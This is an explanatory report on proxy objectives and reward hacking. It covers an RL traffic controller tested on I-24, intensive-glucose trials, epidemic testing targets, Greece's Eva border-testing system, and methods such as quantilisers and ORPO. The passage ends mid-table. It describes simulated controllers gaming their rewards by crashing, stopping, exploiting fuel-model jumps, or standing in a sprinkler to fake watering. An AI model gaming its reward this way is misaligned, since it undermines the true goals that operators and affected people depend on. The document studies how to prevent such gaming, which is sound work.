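In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities working with car makers, tested whether a few controlled cars could save fuel for all the traffic on a highway near Nashville, Tennessee. The cars were meant to reduce stop-and-go waves, which form in dense traffic when each driver brakes a little harder than the one in front. A car that leaves a larger gap can slow down gently and absorb part of the wave. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 97 of the 100 cars used a controller trained by reinforcement learning. A person steered, while the controller adjusted the speed and gap settings of the car's ordinary adaptive cruise control.

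The true objective was the fuel economy of all the vehicles on the road. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, explain that they could have given the controller this figure once, at the end of each simulated run, and zero at every earlier step. A controller learns slowly from such a sparse reward, so they used proxies that were available at every step. The reward for the final version was

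$$r_t = 1 - w_1 a_t^2 - w_2\,(v_t - v_t^{\text{target}})^2 - w_3 F_t - w_4 G_t$$

where $w_1$ to $w_4$ are weights.

The first penalty, on the square of the car's acceleration $a_t$, makes the ride more comfortable and is a second proxy for fuel use. The next penalty keeps the car's speed $v_t$ close to a target from a central server, which uses live traffic data to estimate the speed that will smooth out the waves ahead. $F_t$ is the modelled fuel use at time $t$, averaged over the controlled car and the simulated human-driven cars behind it. $G_t$ is 1 if the car gets too close to the car in front or drops too far behind, and 0 otherwise.

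Without some limit on the gap, the best way to minimise fuel is to stop. A car that uses 7 litres per 100 km at 90 km/h burns 1.75 mL per second, whereas an idling engine might burn 0.25 mL. The stopped car's fuel use per kilometre is infinite because it covers no distance, but a reward calculated at each moment does not reflect this.

The designers arrived at this reward by trial and error, and Jang and colleagues describe the failures along the way.

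| Version | Main change | Behaviour in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalties for the car's own fuel use and for acceleration | Cars crashed to avoid further penalties and left very large gaps |
| 2 | Constant bonus at each step, penalty for gaps outside a set range | Crashes and large gaps continued, and most controllers worsened fuel economy |
| 3 | Fuel use of the 24 cars behind included, longer planning horizon | No crashes or stopping, but the car kept the largest gap allowed |
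| 4 | Small penalty on the gap itself, target speed added as an input | Reasonable gaps, fuel economy of all cars up 23% |
| 5, deployed | Penalty for departing from the target speed, control through cruise-control settings | Reasonable gaps, fuel economy of all cars up 23% |

The crashes in the first version make sense if a crash ended the run. Every term in the reward was a penalty, so a shorter run meant a smaller total penalty. The constant bonus in the second version was probably meant to make longer runs worthwhile, but it did not stop the crashes.

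The second version also produced some controllers that saved fuel for their own car without improving traffic as a whole. Including the cars behind in the reward fixed this, because a controller's reward then rose when it made those drivers brake less.

Even with these changes, a controller that did well in congestion slowed free-flowing traffic from 72 to 52 mph in simulation, raising fuel economy from 36.9 to 49.2 miles per gallon. This was a large improvement by the fuel measure, but few drivers would call it a success, so the designers used a second controller above 60 mph, which left both speed and fuel economy almost unchanged in free flow. After complaints from test drivers, they also limited how far the speed setting could depart from the car's recent speed.

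The team also used smoothed fuel models that represent an average vehicle of each type. A detailed model of one vehicle has sudden jumps where the gears change, and a controller can exploit them by varying its speed in ways that would not save fuel in other cars.

*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) reports fuel savings of over 15% in simulations with many stop-and-go waves when only 4% of the cars were controlled. The larger gaps left by the controlled cars reduced the road's throughput. When the simulation allowed lane changes, other cars filled some of these gaps, which restored part of the throughput but weakened the smoothing.

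### What the cameras on I-24 could establish

On the real highway, 276 cameras along 4.2 miles recorded about 600,000 vehicle trajectories each morning, so the researchers could follow almost all the traffic, not just their own cars. The cameras did not measure fuel, so Jang and colleagues used a model to estimate each vehicle's consumption from its type, speed, acceleration and the slope of the road. The system-wide fuel figures come from these estimates.

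The researchers also did not measure what traffic would have done without the controlled cars. Traffic varies so much from day to day that they did not consider comparing days reliable, and Tuesday, the only weekday without controlled cars, had bad weather. They instead compared vehicles on the same mornings by their distance behind the nearest controlled car.

Vehicles close behind a controlled car varied less in speed and burned fuel at a lower rate than vehicles further back. On the Friday, a measure of the spread of speeds and accelerations in slower traffic was 29% lower within 300 m of a controlled car than between 300 and 600 m. Both results are consistent with the controlled cars damping waves.

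There are other explanations, though. Vehicles close behind the controlled cars were also driving more slowly, and a slower car generally burns less fuel per second even if there are no waves to smooth. Fuel per mile would be a better test, because measuring fuel per second favours slow driving, just as it rewarded stopping during training. The drivers of the controlled cars also had assigned routes and lanes, so the cars' positions were not random and the traffic near them may have differed from the rest anyway. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say that further analysis could change them.

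The test showed that a learned controller could run on a large fleet in ordinary traffic. It is much weaker evidence that the fleet saved fuel overall, and the savings of 15% or 23% are simulation results, not field measurements.

### Tighter glucose control in two randomised trials

Doctors treating high blood glucose face a similar problem, because glucose is easy to measure and survival takes longer to observe. Medical trials can test whether better glucose readings lead to longer lives, which simulations of insulin control cannot do because researchers calculate the simulated patient's health from the readings.

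Seriously ill patients with high blood glucose die more often than those with normal levels. In 2001 Greet Van den Berghe and colleagues reported a trial of 1,548 patients, mostly recovering from surgery, at one hospital in Leuven, Belgium. Keeping glucose between 80 and 110 mg/dL reduced deaths in intensive care from 8.0% to 4.6%. Many hospitals adopted this target, and professional guidelines recommended it.

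*Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (2009) reports the results of NICE-SUGAR, which tested the policy on a wider range of intensive care patients in 42 hospitals, mainly in Australia, New Zealand and Canada. Staff used a computerised protocol to adjust insulin infusions. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (2008) reports the main results of ACCORD, which studied people with type 2 diabetes who had a high risk of heart disease. The trial's target was HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin with glucose attached, which reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. Doctors could use any suitable combination of drugs to reach it.

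| | NICE-SUGAR | ACCORD |
|---|---|---|
| Patients randomised | 6,104 | 10,251 |
| Tight target | 81–108 mg/dL | HbA1c below 6.0% |
| Standard target | 180 mg/dL or less | HbA1c of 7.0–7.9% |
| Level achieved, tight and standard | 115 and 144 mg/dL | 6.4% and 7.5% |
| Deaths with tight control | 829 of 3,010 (27.5%) | 257 of 5,128 (5.0%) |
| Deaths with standard control | 751 of 3,012 (24.9%) | 203 of 5,123 (4.0%) |
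| Period | 90 days | 3.5 years on average |
| Severe low glucose, tight and standard | 6.8% and 0.5% | 10.5% and 3.5% |

(The trials defined severe low glucose differently. NICE-SUGAR counted readings of 40 mg/dL or less, and ACCORD counted episodes that needed medical assistance.)

In both trials, tight control improved the proxy and increased deaths. NICE-SUGAR had one extra death for every 38 patients, and ACCORD had one for every 95. If survival is the true objective and standard treatment is the reference policy, these results meet the definition of reward hacking used by Laidlaw and colleagues, although the optimiser was a medical team following a protocol.

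A better proxy might not have revealed the problem in ACCORD. Non-fatal heart attacks were less common with tight glucose control, at 3.6% against 4.6%. The treatment that killed more people would have looked better in a trial that measured only glucose and non-fatal heart attacks. ACCORD recorded deaths as they occurred, so its safety monitors could act on them, and the organisers ended tight control in February 2008, 17 months early.

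### Why did more patients die?

Low glucose is the most obvious possible cause, since it can damage the brain and disturb the heart. In a later analysis of NICE-SUGAR, patients who had an episode of severe low glucose were about twice as likely to die as those who had none, after adjustment for other differences. But very sick patients are also more likely to develop low glucose, so the analysis could not establish that the episodes caused the deaths.

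Supporters of tight control pointed to differences between NICE-SUGAR and the Leuven trial. Leuven patients received more glucose through a drip, which may have made insulin more useful to them. The Leuven trial used accurate blood-gas analysers, while some NICE-SUGAR hospitals used less reliable bedside meters. The Leuven trial also let glucose rise much higher in its standard group than NICE-SUGAR did, so tight control had more harm to prevent.

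In a 2023 trial by the Leuven group and its partners, none of the 9,230 patients received early intravenous feeding, and a computer algorithm adjusted insulin for those under tight control. About 1% or less of each group had severe low glucose, and 10.5% of patients with tight control died within 90 days, compared with 10.1% without it. This is consistent with low glucose having caused much of the harm in NICE-SUGAR, but the two trials differ in too many other ways to prove it. The results also suggest that tight control has little effect on survival even when a controller achieves it safely.

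The ACCORD deaths are harder to explain. Researchers have suggested several possible causes, including low glucose, weight gain, particular drugs or drug combinations, and the speed at which glucose fell. Later analyses did not find that severe low glucose accounted for the difference between the groups. In one analysis, the extra risk of tight treatment appeared mainly in patients whose HbA1c stayed above 7% despite it. This is evidence against low average glucose as the cause, and suggests that pushing hard for the target was dangerous in patients who did not respond. Chance may also have contributed, since the 95% confidence interval for the increase in the death rate ran from 1% to 46%. ADVANCE, another large trial, lowered HbA1c to 6.5% with a different treatment strategy and found no increase in deaths.

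Clinical targets changed despite this uncertainty. In 2009 the American Diabetes Association and the American Association of Clinical Endocrinologists recommended a blood glucose target of 140–180 mg/dL for most patients in intensive care, compared with an earlier target of no more than 110 mg/dL. The American Diabetes Association kept an HbA1c target of below 7% for many adults with type 2 diabetes, but advised looser targets, such as below 8%, for people with a history of severe low glucose, limited life expectancy or advanced complications. In 2018 the American College of Physicians recommended 7–8% for most patients with type 2 diabetes.

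### What randomisation settles

The Twin Cities consultants had to estimate what would have happened in November if the meters had stayed on, whereas NICE-SUGAR had a standard group for comparison. Random assignment made its two groups similar on average, including in unmeasured ways, and both were treated over the same period in the same hospitals. The difference in deaths was therefore due either to the treatment policy or to chance, and the investigators could calculate how large a difference chance was likely to produce.

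This matters most when the effect is small compared with ordinary variation. Suppose a hospital had simply switched to tight control and its death rate had risen from 24.9% to 27.5%. The staff could easily have blamed sicker patients or a bad winter, while every glucose reading would have made the new policy look successful.

The trials randomly assigned whole treatment policies, not episodes of low glucose or individual drugs, so they did not settle why the patients died. Later analyses of the causes had to compare patients who differed in other ways. They are no more reliable than the comparison of cars near and far from a controlled vehicle on I-24. A randomised result also does not automatically apply elsewhere, as the differing results of the Leuven and NICE-SUGAR trials show.

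A road authority can randomise when a control system runs, although it cannot assign drivers to separate versions of the same freeway. Minnesota could have turned the meters on and off in randomly chosen weeks, which would have spread darkness and bad weather more evenly between the two conditions. The I-24 team could have switched its controllers on and off at random within each morning, leaving time between periods for the traffic to settle. Short periods would miss slower changes, such as drivers leaving home earlier or finding another route, so the Twin Cities consultants had good reason to keep the meters off for weeks. But they had no metered freeways left for comparison, because the department had switched off every meter in the region at once.

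## Case evidence from epidemic response

Governments rarely randomise interventions during an epidemic, so the evidence in this section is weaker than the evidence from the glucose trials. It consists of cases in which officials relied on a count because they could not directly observe infections or the spread of plague.

### How reported cases can fall while infections rise

An infection becomes a reported case only if the infected person is tested and the test detects it. The number of reported cases therefore depends on how many people get tested, who they are and how accurate the tests are. In early 2020 the UK had very few tests. PoliticsHome, in *UK coronavirus testing capacity not increased early enough*, quotes a parliamentary committee's finding that the daily number of tests fell to 1,215 on 10 March, "at a critical time". According to BBC News' *Coronavirus*, the committee blamed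 a lack of capacity for the government's decision in mid-March to limit tests largely to hospital patients.

The table uses invented numbers to show how such a decision can change the figures. In this example, the test detects 80% of infections and wrongly flags 0.5% of uninfected people.

| | Week 1: anyone with symptoms can get a test | Week 2: hospital patients only |
|---|---|---|
| Infected people | 1,000 | 2,000 |
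| Infected people tested | 400 | 100 |
| Uninfected people tested | 3,600 | 300 |
| Reported cases | 338 | 82 |
| Share of tests positive | 8.5% | 20% |

Infections double from 1,000 to 2,000, but reported cases fall by three-quarters. The share of tests that are positive does rise, but it isn't reliable either. If infections had stayed at 1,000 and hospitals had tested 50 infected and 300 uninfected people, the share would still have risen to about 14%.

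Expanding testing causes the opposite problem. If a town of 100,000 people with only 100 infections tests everybody, it will report about 580 cases, 500 of them false positives. A controller rewarded for keeping reported cases low could eliminate most of these reports by testing fewer people.

Hospital admissions depend less on testing policy than case counts do, but they rise later. If infections double every five days and patients enter hospital ten days after infection, today's admissions reflect the epidemic when it was a quarter of its present size.

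### How Eva decided whom to test

Greece avoided some of these problems by testing the people it wanted to know about. From 6 August to 1 November 2020 a learning system called Eva chose which travellers to test at all 40 of the country's points of entry. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, describe the system, which they built with the Greek government. (*Nature* published the work in 2021.)

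Each household completed a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its country and region of origin and one member's age and gender. Households submitted about 42,000 forms per day in August and September, and Greece could test roughly one arriving household in six. The travellers Eva selected had to isolate for 24 to 48 hours while they waited for their results.

Eva began by treating each country as one type of traveller. Once a week, it ran a regression on the last 14 days of results and created a separate type for each region whose travellers had tested positive more often than their country's average. Age and gender were never useful, probably because one person filled in the form for a whole household.

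The next step was to estimate prevalence, the share of each type that was infected. Only about two travellers in 1,000 were infected, so the raw share of positive tests was too noisy to use. For the countries in the data on 1 September, its typical error was about 1.8 percentage points, and a guess of zero for every country would have been more accurate. Eva instead combined each type's results with the average for countries under the same travel rules:

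$$\hat p=\frac{\alpha+P}{\alpha+\beta+n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of recent tests of that type and $P$ is the number of positives. The average for the group of countries is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and $\alpha+\beta$ is the weight given to that average, measured in tests. Suppose the group average is 0.2% and has the weight of 200 tests. A type with one positive in 50 tests then gets an estimate of 0.56% instead of 2%, because 50 tests are weak evidence. A type with 100 positives in 5,000 tests gets 1.93%, close to its raw share of 2%.

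Eva then allocated the day's tests by ranking traveller types on an index that rises with both the estimated prevalence and the uncertainty about it. Of two types with an estimated prevalence of 0.5%, the one with fewer recent tests ranks higher. Testing only the types with the highest estimates would catch the most infected travellers that day, but after a few days there would be no recent results for the other types, and an outbreak among them could go unnoticed.

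The delay in results made this harder. If the index changed only when results arrived, Eva would keep assigning tests to the same top-ranked type all day. Eva solved this by adding the expected result of each test as soon as it assigned one. For a type with an estimated prevalence of 0.5%, it added 0.005 of a positive and 0.995 of a negative. The estimate stayed the same but the uncertainty shrank, so the type's index fell and Eva could choose other types. Eva sent each test to the point of entry with the most tests left, which saved some tests at busier points for rare types that might arrive only there.

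The team also deliberately exaggerated the uncertainty so that every type with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests per fortnight. They considered this enough to distinguish a prevalence of 0.5% from one of 0.1%. The distinction is not very sharp, because 500 tests of a type with 0.5% prevalence would find no positives about 8% of the time.

After a spike in August, exploration directed roughly 40% of tests to travellers whom a system without exploration would not have tested, and lowered the average estimated prevalence among those tested by about 20%. In return, Greece got up-to-date estimates for every common type of traveller. In *Designing the Greek COVID-19 Testing System*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta describe this as one of Eva's two goals.

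### Eva's gains over simpler rules

Bastani and colleagues estimated how many infected travellers other rules would have caught with the same number of tests. The table shows the number Eva caught divided by the estimate for each alternative.

| Alternative rule | August and September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Test travellers at random | 1.85 | 1.36 |
| Test in proportion to the home country's cases per head | 1.45 | 1.09 |
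| Test in proportion to its deaths per head | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Test in proportion to its share of positive tests | 1.25 | 1.14 |

Eva's gains shrank in October because fewer people travelled and Greece could test a larger share of them. If it had tested everyone, choosing whom to test would have made no difference. Eva caught nearly twice as many infected people as random testing. The press summary on Nature Asia is wrong to say that it also caught nearly twice as many as rules based on public statistics.

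The researchers estimated how the alternative rules would have performed by reweighting Eva's results, a method called inverse propensity weighting, because nobody had used those rules at the border. For example, if Eva selected 40% of the arrivals of one type for testing and eight were found to be infected, a rule that tested 10% of them would have found about two. This works because Eva selected at random among travellers of the same type at each point of entry. Border guards also tested 0.6% of all arrivals on their own initiative, and the researchers left these arrivals out.

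Some of their choices probably favoured the alternatives. For instance, they used public statistics that included later corrections, which a border agency would not have had at the time. The comparison doesn't measure how much exploration contributed, though, because no alternative learned from travellers' test results without exploring.

Bastani and colleagues found that public data on cases, deaths and testing barely predicted whether prevalence among a country's travellers was above 0.5%. Models trained on these data scored between 0.504 and 0.523, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Adding the country as an input raised the score to 0.622, probably because countries differed in whom they tested and how they reported. The scores may be slightly too low, because the analysis used Eva's own estimates as the true prevalence, and those estimates contained errors.

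Public case counts also typically lagged nine days behind prevalence among travellers. Travellers were not typical of their country, and those from Germany, for example, were younger than German adults in general. In the months before Eva's launch, 51% of the daily testing figures were undefined, and Spain once reported about −2,000 deaths in a day to correct an earlier total.

Eva's own score, the number of infected travellers it found, was still a proxy. Greece wanted fewer infections among residents and visitors, and nobody measured how many Eva prevented inside the country. Finding and isolating an infected traveller very likely prevents some, so this proxy seems much safer than another government's reported case count.

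### Britain's target of 100,000 tests a day

On 2 April 2020 the British health secretary, Matt Hancock, announced a target of 100,000 tests a day by the end of the month. He later told a UK parliamentary committee that he had chosen the number himself and the prime minister had agreed to it. John Newton, the government's adviser on testing capacity, confirmed that the target had not come from the government's scientific advisory group, according to Research Professional News' *Select committee told about U-turn on antibody tests*.

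Hancock announced that 122,000 tests had taken place on 30 April. But HSJ, a trade journal for health managers, reported in *UK Statistics Authority writes to Matt Hancock* that about 40,000 of these were kits that the programme had posted to people's homes. Nobody knew whether the recipients had used them. HSJ accused the government of changing its counting method to hit the target. Even with the new method, the daily total then fell below 100,000 for eight days in a row.

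On 11 May David Norgrove, chair of the UK Statistics Authority, wrote to Hancock to ask whether the target referred to testing capacity, tests administered, results received or people tested (Norgrove, 2020). These measures can differ a lot. A kit in the post might count towards capacity but has not produced a result, and a patient who takes three tests adds three to the number of tests but only one to the number of people tested. Norgrove also warned that focusing on the national total could hide useful detail, such as which areas were getting tests.

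Hancock (2020) replied on 27 May with a clear definition of the next target, 200,000 tests a day by the end of May. The target would measure capacity, and laboratories would state each day how many tests they could provide. This removed the ambiguity, but laboratories could now meet the target on a day when nobody sent them a sample. Forrester (2020) reported in *Stats watchdog says DHSC coronavirus testing figures ‘inadequate’* that Norgrove was still dissatisfied, and on 2 June called the daily figures "far from complete and comprehensible".

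Defenders of the target point to what the programme built. Hancock (2020) wrote in his reply of 11 June that his department had set up the programme "at great speed" to meet an urgent need. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in 2025 that the country had not been ready to expand testing on the necessary scale, and that doing so mattered more than critics' complaints about his methods. Dido Harding, who took over the test and trace service in May 2020, told the inquiry that year that a small team working about 20 hours a day had delivered the 100,000 tests.

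The target's defenders have a good point that a target can speed up useful work even if officials stretch what counts towards it at the end. Without the posted kits, the total for 30 April was still about 82,000, 67 times the number on 10 March. But there is no way to tell how much of the increase the target caused, because the government badly needed more tests and would have expanded testing anyway. The total is also poor evidence of whether the tests reached the right people quickly enough to prevent infections. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry sets out 2026 schedule*, the inquiry planned to publish its findings on testing, tracing and isolation in 2026.

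### Rat tails in Hanoi

In a much older case, from 1902, residents of Hanoi exploited a measure used in plague control. The French colonial government wanted to kill the city's rats because they spread plague, which was then a global pandemic. Its own efforts were too slow, so it offered residents one cent per rat and accepted a severed tail as proof. Officials then began to notice live rats without tails. Rat catchers were cutting off the tails and releasing the animals, which could then breed and supply more tails.

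The historian Michael Vann, who rediscovered the episode, calls it "a story of the supposedly powerless outsmarting the powerful" in Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*. According to a review of his book in World History Connected, he sees the rat catchers' behaviour as resistance to colonial rule, so greed may not have been their only motive. *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, an interview in Made in China Journal, describes the bounty as part of a wider French attempt to impose a European idea of modernity on Hanoi.

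Judged by the number of tails, the campaign would have seemed to be going well. Luckily, tailless rats are easy to recognise, so officials discovered the trick. If they had asked for whole dead rats, they would have had more trouble telling rats caught in the sewers from rats bred for the bounty.

### Gaming, changes of meaning and omitted costs

In Hanoi, people gamed the measure because they knew what earned the money and could supply it without doing what the French wanted. If HSJ is right, the people who set the target for kits also gamed their measure, by counting kits that had been posted.

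British case counts became misleading in March 2020, without anyone gaming them, when the government changed who could get a test and therefore what a reported case meant. A similar change affected Eva in August, when Greece put several countries on a "grey list" on the same day and required travellers from them to show a negative test before arrival. Earlier results no longer described the people arriving from those countries. Eva temporarily explored much more to learn about the new arrivals, a correction that a controller with a fixed proxy cannot make.

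A measure can also be accurate but omit a harm that the policy causes. Grey-listing a country reduced prevalence among its travellers by about 44% after a week, but it also reduced their number by about 39%, which hurt tourism. A controller that minimised only infected arrivals would grey-list every country or close the border. The simulated policymaker whose reward left out political cost has the same fault.

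People game a proxy differently from an algorithm such as the traffic controller that blocked the on-ramp. The rat catchers understood the purpose of the bounty and invented an action that no official had thought of. The traffic controller, without understanding what the road was for, tried the accelerations its designers allowed and settled on those that earned more reward. Designers can therefore stop an algorithm by removing an action from its list, but the French could not control what people did with rats out of sight. Keeping the scoring rule secret may hinder people, but not an algorithm that receives its score after every step.

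The two can also occur together. If a program funded laboratories according to the capacity they reported, the laboratories could exaggerate, and the program would learn to favour those that exaggerated most.

### Has a learning system ever set restrictions?

No learning system appears to have independently set general restrictions on a real population. The review *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* found no lockdown or mobility policy in practice that relied solely on reinforcement learning, and cited Eva as a rare example of real deployment.

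Eva came closest to full automation. It chose whom to test automatically, and everyone it chose had to isolate for a day or two. But it only suggested countries for grey-listing, and officials decided. Bastani and colleagues considered calculating a cut-off that would balance infected arrivals against lost travel, but they found it hard to get officials to state their preferences, and the officials wanted to remain free to consider other factors. Officials grey-listed ten countries. The researchers estimate that acting on Eva's warnings, instead of waiting nine days for public statistics to catch up, kept out additional infected travellers equal to 6.7% of the number Eva caught in August and September.

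Researchers who train a program to set epidemic restrictions have to express the trade-off between health and the cost of restrictions as a formula. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Empowering Epidemic Response*, list the balance between lives and livelihoods as one of four main topics in this field. The formula in *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (2025) weighs intensive care occupancy against the social and economic cost of restrictions, which can grow the longer the restrictions last. The weights came from simulations and discussions with experts, and policymakers can change them. Intensive care occupancy is a sensible choice because it depends much less on testing policy than case counts do, although it lags behind infections and leaves out illness that never reaches intensive care.

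Another approach avoids choosing the weights in advance. *Evaluating COVID-19 vaccine allocation policies using Bayesian m-top exploration* mentions earlier work on Covid-19 in which a program learns the best available trade-offs between conflicting objectives. Officials could then choose among actual policies, which may be easier than deciding how much weight to give a death.

*Optimization of Infectious Disease Intervention Measures Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds an economic reward to the following health reward:

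$$r_H=N_R-\omega_1N_I-\omega_2N_S-\omega_3N_D$$

$N_R$, $N_I$, $N_S$ and $N_D$ are the day's new recoveries, infections, severe infections and deaths. The paper uses a reward that is nonzero on most days because training with a sparse one is difficult. But rewarding recoveries is risky, because people can recover only if they were infected first. A mild infection subtracts $\omega_1$ from the health reward when it starts and adds 1 when the person recovers. If $\omega_1$ is below 1 and later rewards are discounted only slightly, every mild infection raises the health reward. Leaving recoveries out of the reward would remove this problem.

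*Reward Engineering for Spatial Epidemic Simulations* (Rakhshandehroo and Coombs, 2025) compares five rewards for a simulated person, rather than a government, trying to avoid infection among 40 other people. A fixed reward for every step without infection matches the goal exactly, but the agent learned poorly from it, much as with the emissions reward for traffic signals. The best of the five also rewarded following precautions and moving away from other people, especially infected ones. It used everyone's position and health, which is possible only in a simulator.

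The study also reports that the trained person reduced new infections among the other 40 by between 10% and 21%, compared with someone who moved at random or stood still. This is hard to believe, because each run ended when the trained person became infected, so that person could never have infected anyone. More likely, better policies produced longer runs, which included more of the later stages of the outbreak, when new infections may have been less frequent. If so, the figure mostly measures how long the trained person stayed healthy.

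## Tests of keeping a controller close to a trusted policy

Several methods let a controller raise the proxy but limit how far its behaviour can depart from the reference policy, which is the operator's existing and acceptable way of running the system. Researchers have tested the methods below only in simulators, where they could compare the results with the true reward.

### Sampling from the better options

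In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a simple method of this kind, the quantiliser. It starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as a distribution over the signal plans that a road authority's engineers might choose. It ranks the actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, instead of always taking the action with the highest score.

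A quantiliser discards the rest of the distribution and scales up what remains, so it never makes any action more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. For any cost $c$ that is never negative, including costs nobody has thought of, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c]\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{trusted}}[c]$$

If the engineers' plans cause one serious crash every ten years on average, a quantiliser with $q=0.1$ causes at most one a year.

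In the earlier example with 10,000 signal plans, a software fault filled the shortlist with ten plans whose true gain averaged zero. A quantiliser with $q=0.1$ would pick from the top 1,000 plans. It would have a 1% chance of picking a plan with a faulty score, and its average true gain would be about 1.2, half of what the top ten would have achieved without the fault.

The operator doesn't need to know how the proxy relates to the true objective. But the bound only limits harm to a multiple of existing harm and does not guarantee improvement. It also weakens quickly over repeated decisions. A controller that applies $q=0.5$ to each decision separately can make a particular sequence of ten decisions 1,024 times as likely as before. To keep the bound at 2, it would have to rank whole sequences, which is hard for an insulin pump that chooses 288 doses a day. Laidlaw and colleagues mention quantilisers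 as an alternative to their own method but did not test them.

### A lower bound on the true gain

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to guarantee an improvement, which requires an assumption about the proxy. They call a proxy $r$-correlated if, for some $r>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right]=r$$

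This is the ordinary correlation between proxy and true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The standard deviations $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are also taken over those visits. The definition allows the proxy to be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere.

To measure how far a new policy departs from the reference policy, they use the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures:

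$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}-1\right]$$

Suppose a new policy spends all its time in situations that used to take up a fifth of the time, dividing its time among them in the same proportions as before. It visits each situation five times as often, so the divergence is 4. If the situations used to take up a tenth of the time, the divergence is 9.

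If the proxy return rises by $g$ standard deviations, the true return satisfies

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

We can prove this by standardising both rewards to mean zero and variance one under the reference policy, then subtracting $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. Under the same policy, the difference has mean zero and variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, changing how often the policy visits each situation can raise the mean of the difference by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

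With $r=0.6$ and a proxy gain of two standard deviations, the true gain is at least $(2-0.8\times2)/0.6=0.67$ standard deviations at a divergence of 4. At a divergence of 9, the bound is $(2-0.8\times3)/0.6=-0.67$, so the true return could have risen or fallen. The bound guarantees a gain only when the divergence is below 6.25.

The first case is the best possible one, because a policy cannot raise the proxy by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations. A guarantee requires the increase to exceed 80% of that maximum at $r=0.6$, and 95% at $r=0.3$. If the proxy is normally distributed, moving entirely into the best fifth of its distribution raises it by 1.4 standard deviations, or 70% of the maximum, which is not enough at $r=0.6$. A smaller change of policy could be enough.

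A policy that does anything the reference policy never does has infinite divergence from it, so the bound cannot guarantee that such a policy improves the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for every $r$ below 1 there are processes where some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive bound. In other processes, the policy with the highest bound also achieves the highest true reward.

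For training, the bound suggests maximising

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}\qquad\text{with}\qquad\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

### How similar actions lead to different states

A more common form of regularisation penalises differences between the two policies' action probabilities in each state. This is standard for language models, where one prompt leads to one answer and the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. In a control system, each action affects the states that follow, so small differences can add up.

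Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with the insulin simulator and its cost proxy. At any given reading, the new policy is more likely to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy, so a penalty on differences in actions stays small. But the shortfall accumulates over many doses, and the patient's typical glucose moves far outside the healthy range. The occupancy measure includes the glucose level, so a penalty on differences in occupancy grows as glucose drifts.

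The weakness is general. For almost any penalty on action probabilities, there is provably a process in which some policy earns more proxy reward than the reference policy, even after the penalty, but less true reward. In that process, the reference policy occasionally leaves a good state and can't return, and the new policy leaves twice as often. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the chance of leaving rises from 1% to 2% per step. The two policies choose the same action at least 98% of the time, but the discounted time in the good state falls by a third.

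The choice of divergence also matters. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, a policy raised the probability of an extreme error from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-3}$, but its KL divergence was only about 0.02. Its chi-squared divergence was about a million, because chi-squared grows with the ratio of the two probabilities and KL only with the logarithm of that ratio.

### How ORPO trains a controller

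Nobody can calculate the occupancy measures exactly in a realistic simulator, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio between them. Their method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats five steps.

1. Run the current policy and the reference policy, and record the states and actions that each visits.
2. Train a second neural network, the discriminator, to tell which policy a record came from. If trained perfectly, its output $\hat d(s,a)$ is the logarithm of $\mu_\pi(s,a)/\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)$.
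3. Estimate $\chi^2$ by averaging $e^{\hat d}-1$ over the current policy's records.
4. Replace the proxy reward in those records with $\tilde R-\dfrac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}}\left(e^{\hat d}-1\right)$.
5. Update the policy on the adjusted rewards with proximal policy optimisation.

The penalty is zero in a situation that the current and reference policies visit equally often, and $49\lambda/\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}$ in one that the current policy visits 50 times as often as the reference policy.

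Laidlaw and colleagues had to cap the penalty because training without a cap failed with numerical errors. They also dropped the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating $\chi^2$. A cap weakens the penalty when the controller does things the reference policy almost never does, where the theory relies on the penalty most. In their tests, though, raising or lowering the cap tenfold made little difference.

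### True reward with the best penalty

The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best weight for each kind of penalty. In the fourth simulator, a robot waters tomatoes on a small grid. The robot can exploit the proxy by standing in a sprinkler, which makes all the tomatoes appear watered.

| | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Best penalty on actions | Best penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
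|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
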